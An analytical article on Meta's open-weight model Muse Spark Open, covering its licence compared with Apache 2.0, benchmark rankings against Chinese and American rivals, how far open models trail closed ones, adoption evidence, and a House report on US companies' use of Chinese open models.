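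A start-up could train a small model on 100,000 worked solutions to programming problems written by Muse Spark Open, then publish the model. If a hospital used that model in its booking system, on Lambert's reading it might have to display Meta's label, and might be breaking the rules if its systems count as critical infrastructure. The hospital might not know that Meta's model was involved. It is also doubtful whether the terms would bind someone who found the solutions on a website and never accepted the licence.

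These terms fit badly with Zuckerberg's defence of distillation in August, when he argued that people should be free to learn from whatever they can observe. Meta permits distillation with conditions, which is more generous than banning it. But a developer who has to carry Meta's label and rules into every later model is not as free to learn as Zuckerberg's principle suggests. Anyone who wants training data without these conditions can use Glimmer, though it is a much weaker teacher.

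### Compared with Apache 2.0

| | Muse Model License | Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Selling access to the model | Free below the revenue limit; above it, by agreement with Meta | Free for everyone |
| Label on products | Required | Not required, though anyone passing on the model must include the licence and keep existing notices |
| Forbidden uses | A list, including military and critical infrastructure | None beyond the law |
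| Outputs | Meta's terms apply, according to Lambert | No conditions |
| Familiarity | New, and used by one company | Standard for many years |

The last row matters for a company's legal review. Its lawyers have seen Apache 2.0 many times and will usually approve it without much discussion, but they have to read the Muse Model License in full and judge how a court would interpret it.

Several of Meta's competitors have released models under simpler licences. According to IntuitionLabs, Mistral 3, the largest Qwen3 models and GLM-4.6 all came out under unmodified Apache 2.0 or the similarly permissive MIT licence. These are older models, and Lambert notes that other prominent developers now have revenue clauses too, so Meta's terms are not unusual. But developers who want a simple licence may have a Chinese alternative with fewer conditions.

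### Lambert's criticism and Meta's case

Lambert thinks the licence is the thing most likely to hold Muse Spark Open back. He complains that it combines nearly all the restrictions he has criticised in other open models over the years, and that its list of forbidden uses makes the model "extremely not open-source". The Open Source Initiative's definition supports him.

He doesn't expect the licence to stop most people. No court has tested it, many developers will probably ignore it, and he expects Meta to pursue only the worst violations. He also concedes that licences have not determined which models people adopt so far. He still objects because this could change, and because a company trying to win developers back is taking an "unnecessary strategic risk".

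Because enforcement is weak, the licence terms are most burdensome for the people who take them seriously. A hobbyist can leave off the label and never hear from Meta, but a bank has to ask whether every document the model drafts falls under the licence, and may choose another model to avoid the question.

Meta has said little to defend the terms except that many developers can use the model for free. The best case for the revenue clause is that training a model of this size is expensive, and a host that downloads it pays none of that cost. Under Apache 2.0, such a host could undercut Meta's API with Meta's own model. Asking large resellers for a share of their revenue gives Meta a reason to keep releasing big models. Without such a reason, a company may close its best models, as Alibaba did. Glimmer posed less of a problem because people can run it at home, so hosting it brings in less money.

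That argument justifies the revenue clause but not the rest. Meta could charge large hosts without making small developers display a label, and it could charge hosts and require the label without restricting how people use the model's outputs. Meta would lose little by dropping the terms on outputs, since a company that trains its own model on Muse Spark Open's answers is not reselling Meta's model.

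## Meta's place among open-weight developers by December 2026

In April, Wang wanted developers to have an American alternative to China's open models. Meta released the best one so far, Muse Spark Open, in October. It held that position for three weeks, until Thinking Machines Lab announced a stronger model, Inkling 2 Small, on 5 November. Amazon released Ergo, which was stronger still, on 1 December.

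### The ranking in October

In October, Lambert ranked Muse Spark Open first among American open models, but behind the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. He estimated that Meta's model and Beam, the first model from the start-up Reflection, had together roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. Without those two, he wrote, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one.

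Muse Spark Open scored 39 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index at launch, the same as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46 and GLM 5.3 scored 45, according to 凤凰网's *刚刚，美国最强开源模型发布！放中国只能排第七？* (2026). The outlet asked in that headline whether Meta's model would rank only seventh in China.

That score is much lower than the 57 that Muse Spark 1.2 received in August, but the two are not directly comparable because Artificial Analysis revised the index in between. Lambert put the two models only a point apart.

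Meta's model was cheaper to run than the two Chinese models Lambert ranked above it. *Muse Spark Open vs GLM 5.3 vs Kimi K3* (Aleinikov, 2026) puts its cost at $0.84 per task, compared with about $2 for each of the other two. A company with simple tasks might reasonably have chosen it for that reason.

### What the index measures

Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of the Intelligence Index on 27 October, with nine tests in four groups: office work, programming, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. Each group counts for a quarter of the total. In one of the programming tests, a model changes the code of an open-source project, and the grade depends on whether the project's maintainer would accept the change.

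For example, Raschka (2026), an AI researcher who keeps a gallery of language models, lists the French model Mistral Large 4's scores as 40.6 for office work, 18.9 for programming, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general tasks. Their average is about 26, which matches the model's official total. The model scored 38 on the previous version of the index, so scores from different versions are not comparable.

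The tests are mostly in English and mostly text. Artificial Analysis measures speech and other languages separately, so Muse Spark Open's ability to understand audio does not count toward its score here.

Version 5 also widened the gap between the best open and closed models from 3 points to 12. This may be partly because 60% of the index now comes from tests with private questions or answers. Developers can train models on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and those models then do worse on questions they haven't seen. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison based on 17 benchmarks, put open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. However, version 5 is also harder, which could have widened the gap by itself.

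### The ranking in December

Amazon (2026) published results for Muse Spark Open when it released Ergo. Four of Amazon's 12 tests are also in version 5 of the index and make up 45% of it. The last row of the table shows how many points these four tests would contribute to each model's total, based on the model's results multiplied by the tests' weights.

| Test | Weight | Muse Spark Open | Inkling 2 Small | Ergo | GLM 5.3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
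|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase: long office projects (a rating) | 15% | 1281 | 1527 | 1615 | 1498 | 1672 |
| AutomationBench-AA: jobs across several business apps | 5% | 49.7 | 45.6 | 70.0 | 62.2 | 73.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0: command-line tasks | 10% | 5.1 | 12.9 | 46.2 | 36.9 | 63.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science: research tasks | 15% | 1.0 | 2.9 | 21.3 | 5.7 | 35.7 |
| Points out of 45 | | 9 | 12 | 20 | 15 | 24 |

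Artificial Analysis converts the office rating into points by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. Muse Spark Open's rating of 1281 becomes 0.39, which gives it 5.9 of the 15 available points.

Amazon had an interest in making Ergo look good, and it ran most of the Terminal-Bench tests itself. But Ergo is also well ahead of Meta's model in the first two rows, which come from independent leaderboards. Inkling 2 Small beat Muse Spark Open on 11 of the 12 tests, and Mistral Large 4 beat it on all 12. Muse Spark Open beat Reflection's Beam on nine.

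At launch, Muse Spark Open came within nine points of Kimi K3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks. On the newer version 4.0, GLM 5.3 scored about seven times as high as Meta's model. The older test had probably become too easy to show how far apart the models were.

The difference is much smaller on ordinary professional tasks. On GDPval-AA, Muse Spark Open scored 86.3 and Ergo 86.2. Muse Spark Open also accepts images, audio and video, while Amazon lists Ergo on Hugging Face as a text-generation model. Some developers therefore still had good reason to choose Meta's model in December.

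### How far behind in days

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures in days how far an open model trails closed ones. He finds the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high as the open model and counts the days since the closed model's release. He uses scores from Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale.

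Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. Kimi was therefore 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December. The best American open model, Ergo, scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached on 9 June, so it was 177 days behind on 3 December.

If Muse Spark Open scored below Ergo on this scale too, a closed model had matched it by 9 June. In that case, it was at least 128 days behind closed models when Meta released the weights on 15 October, and at least 177 days behind on 3 December.

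The true figure is probably higher. Kimi K3's weights came out 95 days after a closed model had reached its level. If they came out in July, the month Moonshot released the model, the closed model had reached that level in April. Muse Spark Open scored lower than K3 on the October index, so it was probably at least five and a half months behind at release and at least seven months behind by December.

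Meta had once done much better. By Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-4o in July 2024, putting it only 71 days behind. But the research firm SemiAnalysis, using different tests, found that no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. The two methods differ by five months on when an open model matched GPT-4o, so it is safer to trust the order of the models than the exact number of days.

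Counting days also hides some differences in ability, because the record for closed models rises in jumps. If one release raised the record from 320 to 340, open models scoring 321 and 339 would have the same lag. Raschka also notes that a company may have reached a score privately long before it released the model.

Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Those open models were mostly Chinese. By either measure, American developers who wanted the strongest open model still had to use a Chinese one in December.

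### Who uses Muse Spark Open

Meta appears not to have published download figures for Muse Spark Open, and it named no customers at release. Seven companies sold access to the model on the first day, and developers could also download the weights through Hugging Face and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

The evidence of derived models is thin. Unsloth's converted copy had seven likes on Hugging Face, while Amazon's page for Ergo had about 1,400. The comparison is unfair because people who like a model usually visit the original developer's page.

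Lambert had expected Muse Spark Open to find many users. He wrote that Western open models get "astonishingly more adoption" than Chinese models of the same size and performance, even though the Chinese ones usually come out first. He also thought Meta's model was good enough for the many companies that were starting to run their own AI agents.

But his newsletter, Interconnects, has described the use of open models as "brutally concentrated" in a few of them. If that is still true, falling from first to third among American models in seven weeks could lose Meta more users than one would expect from the scores.

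Download counts would not establish Meta's place among open-weight developers. A company can download a model once and use it to serve millions of people, while an automated system may download the same files every time it restarts. People who use the model through a hosting company download nothing, and downloads of compressed copies may count toward someone else's model. Small models also tend to get more downloads because more people can run them and try them out of curiosity. A full-precision copy of Muse Spark Open takes up about 1.6 terabytes, so it could have far fewer downloads than Muse Glimmer and still be used more.

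The number of tokens a model processes would be a better measure, but companies that run a model privately rarely publish that number. The best evidence about such companies came from Congress and concerned Chinese models.

### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committees had received documents and briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

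Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support. One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The models run on servers in the United States, and neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

The chairs concluded that companies chose Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best closed ones. They compared this with the spread of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace. They warned that removing Chinese models could also take years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

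The comparison is only partly convincing. Nobody in Beijing can switch off a copy of Qwen on an American server, and a company can usually replace a model more easily than a phone network can replace its towers. The chairs' better argument is that a company may not know it depends on a Chinese model, because people can download one, alter it, rename it and build it into other products.

They also found that the United States "lacks a competitive open-weight alternative" at the price and performance companies want. Meta had released Muse Spark Open five weeks earlier to provide one. The first group of recommendations is titled "Build the American Alternative", but the headings of the findings and recommendations do not name Meta or any other American developer.

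The finding agrees with the rankings on performance, since several Chinese models were clearly better than Muse Spark Open. It is less convincing on price, because Meta's model cost less than half as much per task as GLM 5.3. The three companies had also adopted Chinese models before they could have considered Muse Spark Open, so their choices do not show that they rejected it.

An American model would solve only some of the problems the chairs describe. It would reduce dependence on Chinese developers and the risk of hidden behaviour that serves Beijing. But the chairs also warned that someone could strip the safeguards from an open model made by the Chinese company Zhipu, using a few thousand dollars of computing, and then use the model for hacking. People can try the same with any open model, including Meta's.

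The chairs also complained that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, which they saw as a sign that cheap models may become expensive later. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open has a similar clause.

Congress had already advanced a bill in September to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Amazon, rather than Meta, made the chairs' finding out of date when it released Ergo 11 days after the House report.

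### What other developers open and withhold

By December, Meta's policy resembled those of Google and Alibaba more than those of Amazon and Moonshot.

| Developer | Weights it has released | What it keeps closed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open | Muse Wonder and other newer models |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss | Its main GPT models |
| Google | Gemma | Gemini |
| Amazon | Ergo | A faster service on its own chips |
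| Reflection | Beam, its first model | No stronger model announced so far |
| Alibaba | Smaller Qwen models | Its strongest Qwen models, such as Qwen3.7-Max |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, its leading models | The weights of new models, for a short time after launch |

None of these companies is likely to meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviewed 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the definition requires.

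Meta did more than Google in that Muse Spark Open is about 26 times as large as Google's Gemma 4 and comes from a model that Meta was selling as its best six weeks before the release.

Amazon has less reason than Meta to hold back its best model, because it earns money by renting out computers. Customers can download its Ergo model or run it on Amazon's Bedrock service, where the standard version produces more than 400 tokens per second. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that a faster mode reaches 2,200 on Amazon's own chips. Amazon can give away the weights and still sell that speed, which other hosts can't easily match. Zuckerberg made a similar argument for Llama in 2024.

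Amazon's terms are not much simpler than Meta's. In *Podcast #21* (Lambert, 2026), Florian Brand described Ergo's licence as a revenue-sharing licence with a list of acceptable uses. Lambert wondered whether such licences earn developers any money. If they don't, companies may drop the revenue clauses or stop releasing large models.

Meta also keeps some of its cheaper models closed. On 9 November, Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) described Muse Ember, a new Meta model that cost $0.14 per task and was available only through Meta's API and Muse Code. Ember scored eight points below Muse Wonder, so Wang's preference for withholding the most advanced models does not explain why Meta kept it closed. A more likely reason is that Ember was a good product to sell, since it beat the open DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by three points at about a quarter of the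 cost.
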